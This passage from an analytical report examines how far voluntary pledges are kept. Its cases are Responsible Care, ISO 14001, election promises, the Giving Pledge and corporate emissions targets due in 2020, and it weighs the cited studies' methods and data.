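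Reputation, by contrast, gives large companies a commercial reason to keep their word. Charness and Dufwenberg's students had no such reason, because they were strangers who played once. Since these differences have opposite effects, the 73% and 79% of promises that students kept can't be used to forecast how many pledges companies or billionaires will keep.

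## Comparisons across voluntary programmes and election promises

Researchers can't randomly assign chemical companies to make promises, so they compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with similar ones that didn't. Most of these studies measure pollution or breaches of the law rather than whether members did what the programme asked. They are therefore better evidence about whether a programme had an effect than about whether members complied, and a programme can look useless even if every member kept its word.

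### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989 to win back public trust. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution levels. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so even a small cut, such as using less office paper, could arguably have met it. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never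 expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Responsible Care covered 130 of the companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. American facilities have to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the study didn't rely on data that companies chose to publish. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

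Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared each company only with itself in other years, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it hadn't helped its members improve.

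The study also compared the years before and after the launch. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could therefore have cut its pollution substantially and truthfully reported the "ongoing reduction" it had promised, while companies that had promised nothing did at least as well.

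The main rival explanation is that members were different to begin with. They were larger and better known, and they polluted more than others of their size and type. King and Lenox suspected that some joined to hide poor records, since a shared code makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. But members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier in 1990 and leave them less real pollution to cut afterwards. The programme may also have pushed non-members to improve by turning critics' attention to them, in which case the comparison understates its benefits. Companies choose whether to join an AI industry forum too, so the gap that Wang and colleagues found between forum members and other signatories of the White House commitments needs the same caution.

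The researchers measured how well known companies were by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised. Well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, as one would expect if they had more to lose from the industry's bad name, but they didn't cut their relative emissions significantly faster.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear operators' programme, run through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cited earlier research crediting the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute has fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limits competition between them, so its success can't be attributed to sanctions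 alone.

The results above describe the original version of Responsible Care, which has since changed. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry told critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report according to which his work with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

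### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, launched it in 1996. Like Responsible Care, it sets rules for management, not pollution, but a facility must pass an outside audit to be certified and further audits every year after that. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. That is more than it costs to sign most pledges, though it may be trivial to a large company.

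In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) tested whether certified facilities obeyed clean air law more often. They studied 3,709 US facilities, 151 of them certified by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. They controlled for its size, industry, earlier inspections, and compliance record in 1995 and 1996, before the standard existed.

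They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or roughly four weeks a year. The unadjusted difference was much smaller. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others about 12.5%, a gap of four days a year. (Even this is uncertain, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which doesn't fit with 96% of the facilities averaging 12.5%.)

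The adjusted figure is so much larger because the statistical model estimates that, without certification, the facilities seeking it would have done worse than average and been out of compliance about 19% of the time. That estimate depends on assumptions the data can't fully test. For example, one version of the model assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek certification. The result held across several changes of method, but the researchers had no data on other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, which may explain some of the effect.

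Comparing the two programmes does not establish that auditing explains their different results. The two studies measured different things, since a facility can obey the law without reducing its emissions, and a chemical trade association differs from a global standard in many ways besides auditing. Potoski and Prakash only conjectured that auditing was the reason, although the managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly said that audits discouraged shirking.

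*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* narrows the first of these gaps by evaluating ISO 14001's effect on environmental performance. It finds that, among thousands of US manufacturing facilities, the standard attracted those with better records, and that they improved further after adopting it. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the dirtier companies. An audit may therefore work partly by putting off companies that expect to fail it, much as the more demanding education requirement did in Spence's example.

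ISO 14001 auditors check that a facility has a working management system, but they don't require it to show that it breaks the law less often. An auditor could similarly confirm that an AI company has a committee and a procedure for assessing risks without finding out whether the procedure would ever stop a release. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that a company follows the standard between audits. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified companies in China chose how far to comply according to what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected those customers to impose.

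### Evidence from many programmes

A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies, so its conclusions depend less on any one programme. One by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides covered more than 30,000 companies and, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), found that companies in voluntary environmental programmes did worse than those outside them. The EPA had spent $69 million on such programmes the previous year. Pooling doesn't remove selection bias, however. If dirtier companies are more likely to join, as they were in Responsible Care, the average can have the same bias as the individual studies. The poor results of weak programmes could also hide the success of strong ones in an overall average.

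Newer work addresses that second problem. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and compared the programmes by the quality of their governance, meaning how rigorous their internal rules and checks were. Better governance predicted more improvement in members' environmental and financial performance. *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, a dissertation with its own meta-analysis, also finds that differences in design explain why two decades of studies reached conflicting conclusions.

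This is probably the best evidence that design matters, but it is less useful for choosing one. Rigorous programmes tend to have several strengths at once, so their success can't be attributed to any single one. Strict programmes may also attract companies that can already afford to do well, which would produce the same pattern even if the rules changed nothing.

There is also evidence against relying on certification alone. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* reviews schemes that certify goods and services as environmentally friendly. It identifies 37 relevant studies, only 14 of which used methods likely to give credible results. Only six of those 14 found benefits. That is a weak record for a feature that advocates of pledges often recommend, though the other eight studies don't prove that certification failed, since a small study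 can miss a real benefit.

Researchers have studied specific targets less than audits. In a 2007 comparison in the magazine Resources, the estimated effects of voluntary programmes ranged from zero to 28%, and were no more than 10% for those concerned with energy. The only programme outside energy and climate in that comparison was the EPA's 33/50, named after its goals of cutting releases of selected toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. Potoski and Prakash cite research finding that those releases fell significantly after companies joined. They also cite a study of electric utilities that promised the government they would reduce emissions, but cut their carbon dioxide no more than other utilities did. The contrast is consistent with the idea that numerical goals help, but toxic chemicals may also have been cheaper to cut than carbon dioxide, and two programmes are too few to distinguish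 between these explanations.

### Regulators who are watching

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies that promise to police themselves do so. Among US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, they compared those that had made this promise under different kinds of enforcement. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

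These findings fit together if a threat brings in companies that want only to placate the regulator. Maxwell and colleagues' theory, in which companies restrain themselves to prevent legislation, would predict many such signatories. Surveillance then matters after the promise, because it makes a lapse easier to detect (a higher d in the model above). Monitoring a company's competitors too should reassure it that they aren't saving money by cheating.

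Selection could again explain the difference. A facility that volunteers without being threatened may have intended to improve anyway. Regulators also don't choose at random where to inspect, and places with many inspectors may have residents who press companies to behave. But more inspections should uncover more violations, making closely watched facilities look worse. This bias would tend to hide the effect of surveillance.

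Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promise, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Potoski and Prakash, by contrast, inferred that facilities with worse records gained more from certification, because they estimated a reduction of 6.5 percentage points among facilities with perfect past records and 7.7 in the full sample. That difference is small compared with the estimates' margins of error, so it is weak evidence that poor performers benefit most.

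The evidence on punishment is harder to interpret. Potoski and Prakash found better compliance in states whose regulators were less inclined to fine violators, but worse compliance in states that gave companies legal protection for violations they uncovered in their own audits. Both policies are lenient, so the findings conflict on whether leniency encourages cooperation. In both cases the causation could also be reversed, since a state may relax its enforcement because local companies already behave well.

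A law covered the pollution that all these facilities had promised to control, and inspectors could enter their premises. No inspector has comparable powers over bequests promised under the Giving Pledge. The findings therefore apply best to pledges backed by a regulator with related legal powers.

### Election promises

Political parties also make public promises that no court will enforce. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) applied common definitions to more than 20,000 such promises from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. The findings challenge the popular view that parties break their promises.

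Parties that governed alone kept a larger share of their promises than parties in coalitions, whether or not they had a legislative majority. Thomson and colleagues found that a coalition party was most likely to keep a promise if it supplied the head of government and if another governing party had promised something similar. The natural explanation is that coalition partners can block a promise. Another possible explanation is that parties used to governing alone write different promises, perhaps because they expect voters to blame them for every failure.

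Evidence from Canada supports the first explanation. According to *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?*, parties in Quebec keep a smaller percentage of their promises than federal parties do. The study attributes this partly to the province having to share jurisdiction, power and money with the federal government. FedEx's reliance on fuel suppliers limits it in a similar way.

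Governments have several advantages over companies in keeping promises. A government can turn a promise into law, raise taxes to pay for it and order officials to carry it out. It also faces an opposition party that gains votes by exposing its failures, and journalists who cover politics every day. Few companies have a rival dedicated to checking their past sustainability reports. Voters can use this scrutiny if the promise is clear enough. According to a summary of *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, most citizens are sceptical about parties' promises in general but can often tell accurately whether a specific one was kept.

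Easy promises can inflate the rate as well. A party that promises not to abolish a popular benefit can succeed by doing nothing, and one that promises to finish a half-built railway may only be describing current policy. If a party keeps 95% of 40 easy promises and half of 60 hard ones, its fulfilment rate is 68%. If it makes another 40 easy promises and keeps them at the same rate, the figure rises to 76%, although it has kept no more of the hard ones. Researchers also can't score a promise that is too vague to test, so the rate leaves out part of what the party told voters.

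Promises that governments make to one another at summits, such as those of the G7 group of large economies, are closer to voluntary pledges, because the other members can't compel a government to act. Their measured compliance can depend heavily on how partial success is scored. If all seven governments deliver half of what they agreed, a scorer who gives half marks reports 50% compliance and one who requires full delivery reports zero. The same scoring problem arises when a company promises to cut its emissions by 20% and cuts them by 15%.

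These rates measure whether pledges were kept, not what effect they had, so a high rate for political parties is consistent with a poor result for Responsible Care.

### Features and findings

In the table, a feature is "supported" if the studies that tested it mostly agree, "mixed" if they conflict or can't separate its effect from those of other features, and "untested" if none of the studies compared pledges with and without it.

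| Feature | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | The 33/50 programme did better than the utilities' promises, but they differed in more than wording | Untested |
| Deadline | No comparison of similar pledges with and without one | Untested |
| Outside checking | Favourable results for ISO 14001, but only 6 of 14 credible studies of product certification found benefits | Mixed |
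| Rigorous governance as a whole | Predicted better environmental performance across 23 programmes (Flankova and colleagues) | Supported |
| Surveillance by regulators or customers | Predicted follow-through in the United States (Short and Toffel) and among certified companies in China (Christmann and Taylor) | Supported |
| Reputational stakes | Well-known chemical companies joined more often but didn't improve significantly faster (King and Lenox) | Mixed |
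| Cost of keeping the pledge | No study compared cheap and expensive promises within one programme | Untested |
| Power to keep the pledge alone | Parties governing alone kept more promises (Thomson and colleagues); no comparable test for companies | Supported for parties |
| Freedom to change the terms | No comparison of fixed and adjustable pledges | Untested |
| Good past record | Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through (Short and Toffel) | Supported |

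## Estimating how far the Giving Pledge has been kept

Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise to give away most of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills, to recipients they choose. Gifts to their own foundations count, as do gifts to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors set money aside for charity now and pick the charities later. Political donations don't count. Signatories don't have to disclose what they give, and nobody inspects their finances, whereas regulators could inspect the factories that joined voluntary environmental programmes.

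According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Bill and Melinda Gates considered four principles for the pledge: "Give big. Give smart. Give now. Give to inequities." Buffett didn't want to preach to other billionaires, and the final version asks them only to give big. Bill Gates called the 50% threshold a "low bar" meant to encourage people to join.

Because the Pledge doesn't require signatories to give now, it is almost impossible to show that a living signatory has broken it. A billionaire who has given nothing in 15 years may have a will that leaves everything to charity. Even a published will would prove little, since the signatory could still change it. The terms also don't fix a date for measuring a signatory's wealth. Someone who signs with $2 billion, gives away $1.2 billion and later leaves $10 billion to heirs has given away 60% of the original fortune but only 11% of the total.

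### The 2025 estimate

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) attempted an estimate anyway in *The Giving Pledge at 15*. They work at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive American think tank. They counted 256 signatories, 194 of them American, treating each couple or family as one. Using foundations' tax returns, Forbes's wealth estimates, published lists of large donors and press reports, they looked closely at the 57 Americans who signed in 2010, 43 of whom were still living, and at all 22 American signatories who had died.

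For living signatories, the study divides a person's gifts by the sum of those gifts and their current wealth, on the reasoning that without giving they would be richer by at least the amount of the gifts. The table applies this formula to several well-known signatories, using the study's figures for everyone except Buffett.

| Signatory | Given ($bn) | Wealth left ($bn) | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
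| Laura and John Arnold | 4.76 | 2.93 | 62% |
| MacKenzie Scott | 19 | 24 | 44% |
| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | 58 | 136 | 30% |
| Warren Buffett, at his death | 66 | 157.5 | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | 9.8 | 173 | 5% |
| Larry Ellison | 1 | 162 | 0.6% |

The study found that the Arnolds were the only living signatories from 2010 who had given away more than half their wealth. But this result covers only the 32 living signatories who were still billionaires. A signatory with $1.5 billion who gave away $1 billion would have kept the Pledge but been excluded. Another 11 living signatories were no longer billionaires, and the researchers attributed seven of those cases largely to giving. David and Barbara Green, for example, gave away ownership of Hobby Lobby, their chain of craft shops. The study doesn't show that all seven gave away half, but if they did, 8 of 43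 living signatories from 2010 had kept the Pledge (19%), rather than 1 of 32 (3%).

The 32 had given 17.8% of their combined wealth and would have needed to give another $367 billion to reach half. This finding is harder to dispute because adding a few people with less than $1 billion each would barely change it.

Press coverage made the result look worse. According to the headline of an article by Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge*, only 9 of the 256 had followed through. The 9 are the Arnolds and eight dead signatories, and the 256 are everyone who ever signed. Collins and colleagues had systematically assessed at most 65 of the 256, so the headline counts the other 191 as failures without evidence.

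### How rising wealth lowers the score

Buffett gave away almost 14 times as much as the Arnolds, but his score was less than half of theirs. According to *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026), he had given at least $66 billion when he died and had about $157.5 billion left. His score was 66 ÷ (66 + 157.5), or 29.5%. If his remaining fortune had instead been about $47 billion, his net worth when the Pledge began, the same gifts would have given him a score of 58%.

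The formula counts gifts at their value on the day of giving but remaining wealth at today's value. This lowers the scores of people who give early, even though the researchers who devised the measure want billionaires to give sooner. Suppose a founder owns shares worth $1 billion and immediately gives half of them to charity. The other half then grows sevenfold, to $3.5 billion. The founder's score is 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%. A founder who had kept all the shares until today and then given half would score 50%.

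Scores can also fall when nobody changes their behaviour. Zuckerberg and Chan's fortune grew from $173 billion in March 2025 to $243 billion that July, which would have lowered their score from 5.4% to 3.9% if they gave nothing in between. One argument for still using current wealth is that the Pledge covers most of a person's wealth, including what they gain after signing, so signatories who grow richer have to give more.

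Buffett's estate shows that the portion of wealth a pledger gives away while alive can be a poor guide to the final total. His last plan was to transfer all his remaining shares in Berkshire Hathaway, his investment company, to four family foundations by the end of 2034. Those shares were worth more than $156 billion when he died. If his children carry out the plan and the value doesn't change, the portion of his wealth given away will rise from 29.5% to about 99%.

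He had revised this plan repeatedly. In 2024 he intended the shares to go to a trust, and his three children would have about ten years to give the money away by unanimous agreement. In July 2026 he instead named the four foundations and set the 2034 deadline, according to *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His 2010 pledge letter had gone further than the Pledge by saying that charities should spend the proceeds within ten years after his estate is settled. The 2034 deadline covers only the transfer of the shares, so the foundations could hold the money for longer. Buffett therefore loosened his promise about how soon the money would be spent, but he kept his promise about how much he would give, which is all the Pledge's terms cover.

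### Signatories who have died

Signatories who have died are a better test than living ones because their pledges have fallen due. Collins and colleagues found that 8 of the 22 dead American signatories (36%) had given away at least half their wealth. Some of the other estates were still unsettled, so the rate could rise.

The study's count is wrong because it includes 22 signatories but lists only 8 who kept the Pledge and 13 who didn't. It also lists Chuck Feeney separately as the only one who gave away everything before dying, but he is one of the eight, not a ninth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) names the eight as Feeney, T. Boone Pickens, Victoria Sant, Lorry Lokey, Barron Hilton and three couples (the Sandlers, the Stanleys and the Stowerses). Nothing explains what happened to the 22nd signatory. If that person also kept the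 Pledge, the rate would be 41%.

The formula for signatories who have died has a more serious flaw. It divides all of a signatory's gifts, including bequests, by the sum of those gifts and the signatory's wealth at death, which already includes the bequests, so the denominator counts them twice. Someone who gave nothing while alive and left $600 million of a $1 billion estate to charity would have kept the Pledge, yet the formula gives 600 ÷ 1,600, or 37.5%. If they had left the whole estate to charity, it would give only 50%.

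The researchers don't seem to have applied this formula consistently. It would give Hilton, the hotel heir, 44%, but they reported 77%. The figures for the banker David Rockefeller fit the formula. He gave $1.7 billion, including about $0.7 billion from his estate, and was worth $3.3 billion when he died. The formula gives 34%, or 40% if the bequest counts only once. Correcting it doesn't change the conclusion about any dead signatory whose finances the study describes in detail, but it might for some of the others.

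The Giving Pledge nevertheless names Rockefeller among signatories who "have met or are well on their way to meeting" their promise. He died in 2017, so only "have met" could apply to him. One possible explanation is that most of his estate was in trusts for his children. If the money in those trusts wasn't his to give, he may have kept the Pledge.

The same question arises with Albert Ueltschi, an aviation entrepreneur who died a month after signing in 2012. He had moved about half his assets into trusts for his heirs, which reduced his estate to $2.1 billion, and he gave about $400 million to charity. Collins and colleagues put the share he gave at 16%. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Giving Pledge at 15* quotes an earlier assessment that he had technically complied, because much of his estimated $4 billion fortune no longer legally belonged to him. The trusts can't fully explain this disagreement,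 since $400 million is less than a fifth of even the $2.1 billion. His will also provided that charities would get nothing if there was no estate tax when he died.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, died in 2018 with $20 billion, after giving away $2 billion. His foundation has received almost $1 billion more from his estate. The Giving Pledge presents Allen as an example of fulfilling the pledge through an estate, but Collins and colleagues considered it unclear whether his sister, who now directs the foundation, would give away enough. Their study puts the wealth of the 14 dead signatories from 2010 at $59 billion and that of all 22 dead signatories at $43.4 billion. These figures can't both be right, since the 22 include the 14, but Allen's fortune was at least a third of either total, so his case matters a great deal for any estimate in dollars.

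Vanberg's experiment with switched partners suggests that heirs may not feel bound by a promise they didn't make. The Pledge runs a group for signatories' children and grandchildren, who have discussed how strictly to follow their elders' charitable intentions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

### Objections to the study

The Giving Pledge replied that the study relied on incomplete data and excluded gifts to foundations. The second objection is wrong, because the study's formula counts those gifts in full. The Arnolds gave mostly to their own foundation, so their score depends on counting such gifts.

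The first objection is right, and Collins and colleagues acknowledged the problem. Donor-advised funds don't have to name their donors, some signatories give through private companies that disclose little, and others give anonymously. The gap could be large for Steve Case, who founded America Online, and his wife Jean. Collins and colleagues counted $142 million in gifts from the couple, but the Cases had told The Chronicle of Philanthropy by 2019 that they had given more than $300 million and had arranged their estates to satisfy the Pledge. Nobody has verified the higher figure, which would double their share from about 6% to 12%. That is still far below half, so missing gifts of this size wouldn't raise most low scores to half.

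A stronger reply is that the Pledge isn't due while a signatory is alive. Collins and colleagues called it "unfulfilled, unfulfillable" because fortunes are growing faster than their owners give them away. That growth is a good reason to doubt that many signatories will give away half their wealth during their lifetimes, but they can still keep the Pledge through their wills, which can transfer a whole fortune however fast it has grown.

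The study's other main criticism is that most of the money goes to private foundations. It estimated that the 2010 signatories had given $206 billion, of which $164 billion, or 80%, went to these foundations. Such gifts count under the Pledge's terms, so they aren't evidence of a breach, but a foundation can take decades to pass the money on. American law requires it to pay out only about 5% of its assets a year, and a foundation that earns more than it pays out will never run out of money. The living 2010 signatories' foundations held $120 billion in 2023 and paid out a median of 9.2% that year, which is above the legal minimum, although some of what foundations pay out goes to donor-advised funds or salaries.

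The Institute for Policy Studies campaigns for higher taxes on large fortunes and stricter rules for foundations, and its study harshly criticises some signatories. Readers therefore have reason to check choices such as leaving out former billionaires, but this doesn't make the underlying figures wrong. The institute published its data, so critics can recalculate the scores.

### Signatories compared with other billionaires

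Whether signatories keep the Pledge is a separate question from whether it makes them give more. According to the Giving Pledge, seven of the ten most generous American philanthropists of 2026 are signatories, although only about 13% of American billionaires had signed by 2025. This does not show that the Pledge increases giving, because signatories differ from other billionaires in ways that affect how much they give.

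Sadeh, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2014), in *Why Give Away your Wealth?*, studied 472 American billionaires, 76 of whom had signed the Pledge. After accounting for age, sex and wealth, self-made billionaires were 19 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had inherited their fortunes. Each additional $10 billion of wealth raised the likelihood by about 8 points. Coupe and Monteiro (2016), in *The Charity of the Extremely Wealthy*, also found that self-made billionaires were more likely to sign. Self-made billionaires were also more likely to appear on lists of major donors, and gave more when they gave. Signatories would therefore probably give more than other billionaires even if the Pledge had no effect.

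Neither study tested whether joining the Pledge led people to give more. That would require comparing signatories with billionaires of similar wealth, origins and earlier giving, before and after the signatories joined. Earlier giving matters because many of the first signatories, including Michael Bloomberg and Ted Turner, were already famous donors. The eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife had publicly promised to give away most of their wealth about a decade before the Pledge existed. As of 2019, the Gates Foundation, which hosts the Pledge, had never formally evaluated it, and Bill Gates had said that nobody would ever be able to measure how much more it led people to give.

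### Fewer signatures and a campaign to leave

The Pledge attracted 113 families in its first five years, 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that, according to New York Times figures that The American Bazaar reported. (These add up to 228, fewer than the 256 that Collins and colleagues counted, so the two counts must be based on different rules.) Only four signed in 2024, although 14 did in 2025. A slowdown was likely because the most willing billionaires would have signed first, but the number of American billionaires more than doubled between 2010 and 2025, so the founders had many more people to recruit.

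The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times that he had privately urged about a dozen signatories to withdraw, and that most of those he had spoken to at least regretted signing (Shibu, 2026, *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows*). Thiel also said he warned Elon Musk, who signed in 2012, that his money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates. The Pledge does not require this, since signatories choose their own causes and the organisation distributes no money. Thiel said Musk asked whether he was supposed to give the money to his children instead (Coacci, 2025, *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*).

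Changes to two signatories' pledges became public. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed in 2019, and his letter disappeared from the Pledge's website in 2024. He announced nothing, so this is closer to a disappeared pledge than a withdrawn one. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, announced in 2025 that he was "amending" his pledge to fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures, which the Pledge doesn't cover. He had given away less than 1% of his wealth by then, so keeping the original promise would still have cost him more than $80 billion.

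Buffett defended the Pledge in March 2026, calling it "quite a success" and saying that he still approached possible members on a small scale. Taryn Jensen, the Pledge's interim head, told Angelo that many signatories had already met their commitments (*Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, 2026). She didn't give a number, so outsiders can't compare her claim with the institute's estimate.

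Press accounts of Armstrong's and Ellison's decisions report no lost business, resignations or penalties from the Pledge. Some commentators welcomed the departures, including the economist Tyler Cowen, whose column on them was titled *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'*. A signatory whose friends and business partners share that view may lose nothing by leaving and could even gain, which would make L negative in the earlier model. Signatories who stay but give little have mostly faced unflattering articles, and those who die without giving half can no longer be punished.

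The Giving Pledge has removed at least two signatories from its website, but neither because of how much they had given. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was removed after his arrest and indictment for fraud in 2022. The other, a banker, was removed in 2023 after the release of documents from a criminal investigation.

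## Corporate climate targets that have fallen due

Outsiders can eventually check most corporate climate targets because they have a date. But most net-zero pledges fall due between 2030 and 2050, so the best evidence on outcomes comes from more modest emissions targets that ended in 2020.

### What companies promise to cut

Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three categories. Scope 1 emissions come directly from things a company owns or controls, such as an airline's jet engines. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its suppliers and customers, such as those from making the steel in its buildings or using its products. An oil company's scope 3 emissions include those from the petrol its customers burn, so a target limited to scopes 1 and 2 leaves out most of the emissions its business causes.

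An absolute target limits a company's total emissions, while an intensity target limits them relative to something else, such as sales. If a company's emissions rise from 100 to 125 tonnes while its sales grow from $100 million to $150 million, its emissions per dollar of sales fall by 17%. It would meet a target to cut intensity by 15% while emitting 25% more.

Net zero means cutting greenhouse gas emissions as far as possible and removing from the air as much as is still emitted. In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from carbon neutrality, which relies on offsets (payments for emissions cuts elsewhere). They add that the distinction may affect a company's image more than its actions.

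### Targets that ended in 2020

The 1,041 companies that Jiang and colleagues studied produced 2.5 billion tonnes of scope 1 emissions in 2020, about 5% of the world's annual emissions. The researchers included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. They left out scope 3 emissions, which companies control less and measure less consistently. The targets called for an average cut of 24%.

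| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Some press accounts swap the numbers of achieved and failed companies, which makes it look as if only one company in twelve succeeded.

Among the 721 companies with a known outcome, 88% met their targets. If all 320 companies whose targets disappeared had missed them, the fulfilment rate for all 1,041 would be 61%. Jiang and colleagues compared these 320 companies' reported emissions for 2020 with the targets the companies had stopped mentioning. They could do this only for absolute targets, because they didn't have the sales or output figures needed to check intensity targets. That left 117 companies, according to Columbia News Service, and 63.2% of them would have missed. If the same share of all 320 missed, about 118 met their targets, and the overall fulfilment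 rate would be 72%.

The 72% rate is based on the assumption that the other 203 companies did as well as the 117. They may have done better, since a growing company can meet an intensity target without reducing its total emissions. The rate could be anywhere from 65% (if they all missed their targets) to 84% (if they all met them).

Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that companies drop targets they expect to miss. Companies whose targets disappeared were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years than companies that met theirs. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they reduced their emissions, probably because some companies had replaced their 2020 target with a more ambitious one. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of these companies dropped out in 2020. But it may have inflated the number of successes, since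 an airline that grounded its planes, for example, would have met almost any absolute target that year.

Companies reported all these outcomes to CDP themselves. The researchers confirmed that companies reporting failure had cut their emissions by less than those reporting success, so the labels are informative on average, but a particular company could still have overstated its progress. According to IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), accounting choices alone can make a company's reported emissions vary by roughly a factor of two. That is far more than the 24% cut in a typical 2020 target, so a company that changed its accounting method partway through could appear to have met its target without cutting its emissions.

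Outsiders can't easily check individual cases. Shirley Lu, one of the researchers, told Columbia News Service that their agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared. CDP has also removed a search function that gave the public limited access to companies' answers.

Companies that never answered CDP's survey are missing from the results. Aldy and his colleagues collected targets from the public reports of 2,986 US companies and found that, by 2023, CDP's data missed 58% of the companies with targets. The gap was much smaller in the early 2010s, so it probably distorts the results for 2020 less than it would a similar study of 2030 targets.

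### Which companies met their targets

Companies that received more media coverage on greenhouse gases were more likely to achieve their targets and less likely to let them disappear. Failures and disappearances were less common in countries with greater press freedom. Companies from common-law countries, such as the United States, also did better than those from civil-law countries, such as France. About 71% of US companies met their targets, compared with 60% of those in the European Union.

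Jiang and colleagues suggest that media scrutiny helps hold companies to account, which fits the theory that pledges are more likely to be kept when people can detect a lapse. But these are simple comparisons between overlapping groups. US companies made up a fifth of the sample, so anything else that made their targets easier to meet would also make common law appear to help. Journalists may also write more about companies that already take climate change seriously.

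More surprisingly, companies did worse in countries that require them to disclose environmental information. There, 57% achieved their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, and 34% of targets disappeared, compared with 22%. Companies were also less likely to achieve their targets, and targets were more likely to disappear, in countries that put a price on carbon emissions.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies in these countries may face more pressure to meet their targets, which would make dropping a target less damaging than openly missing it. One would expect this pattern if companies were punished more for missing a target but faced no greater risk for staying silent about it. Or companies in countries without such rules may report their results less reliably, so that some of their apparent successes aren't real.

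The data don't show which explanation is right, but one detail favours the second. Among companies that reported an outcome, 14% of those in countries with mandatory disclosure admitted failure, compared with 8% of those elsewhere. If companies in countries with mandatory disclosure were only hiding more of their failures, a smaller share should have admitted one. But those companies may also have had harder targets, and both explanations could be partly true. Either way, a general duty to disclose environmental information evidently didn't force companies to account for every target they had announced.

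Achievement rates were highest in health care, finance, real estate and information technology, which emit relatively little, and lowest in materials and energy. Only two energy companies admitted failure, but about 39% of companies in the industry had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any industry. Ranking industries by admitted failures alone would make energy companies look unusually reliable.

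More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. Difficulty may still matter, because companies choose their own targets and presumably aim for what they think they can manage. A company that could easily halve its emissions may promise a 40% cut, while one that would struggle to cut 10% may promise 5%.

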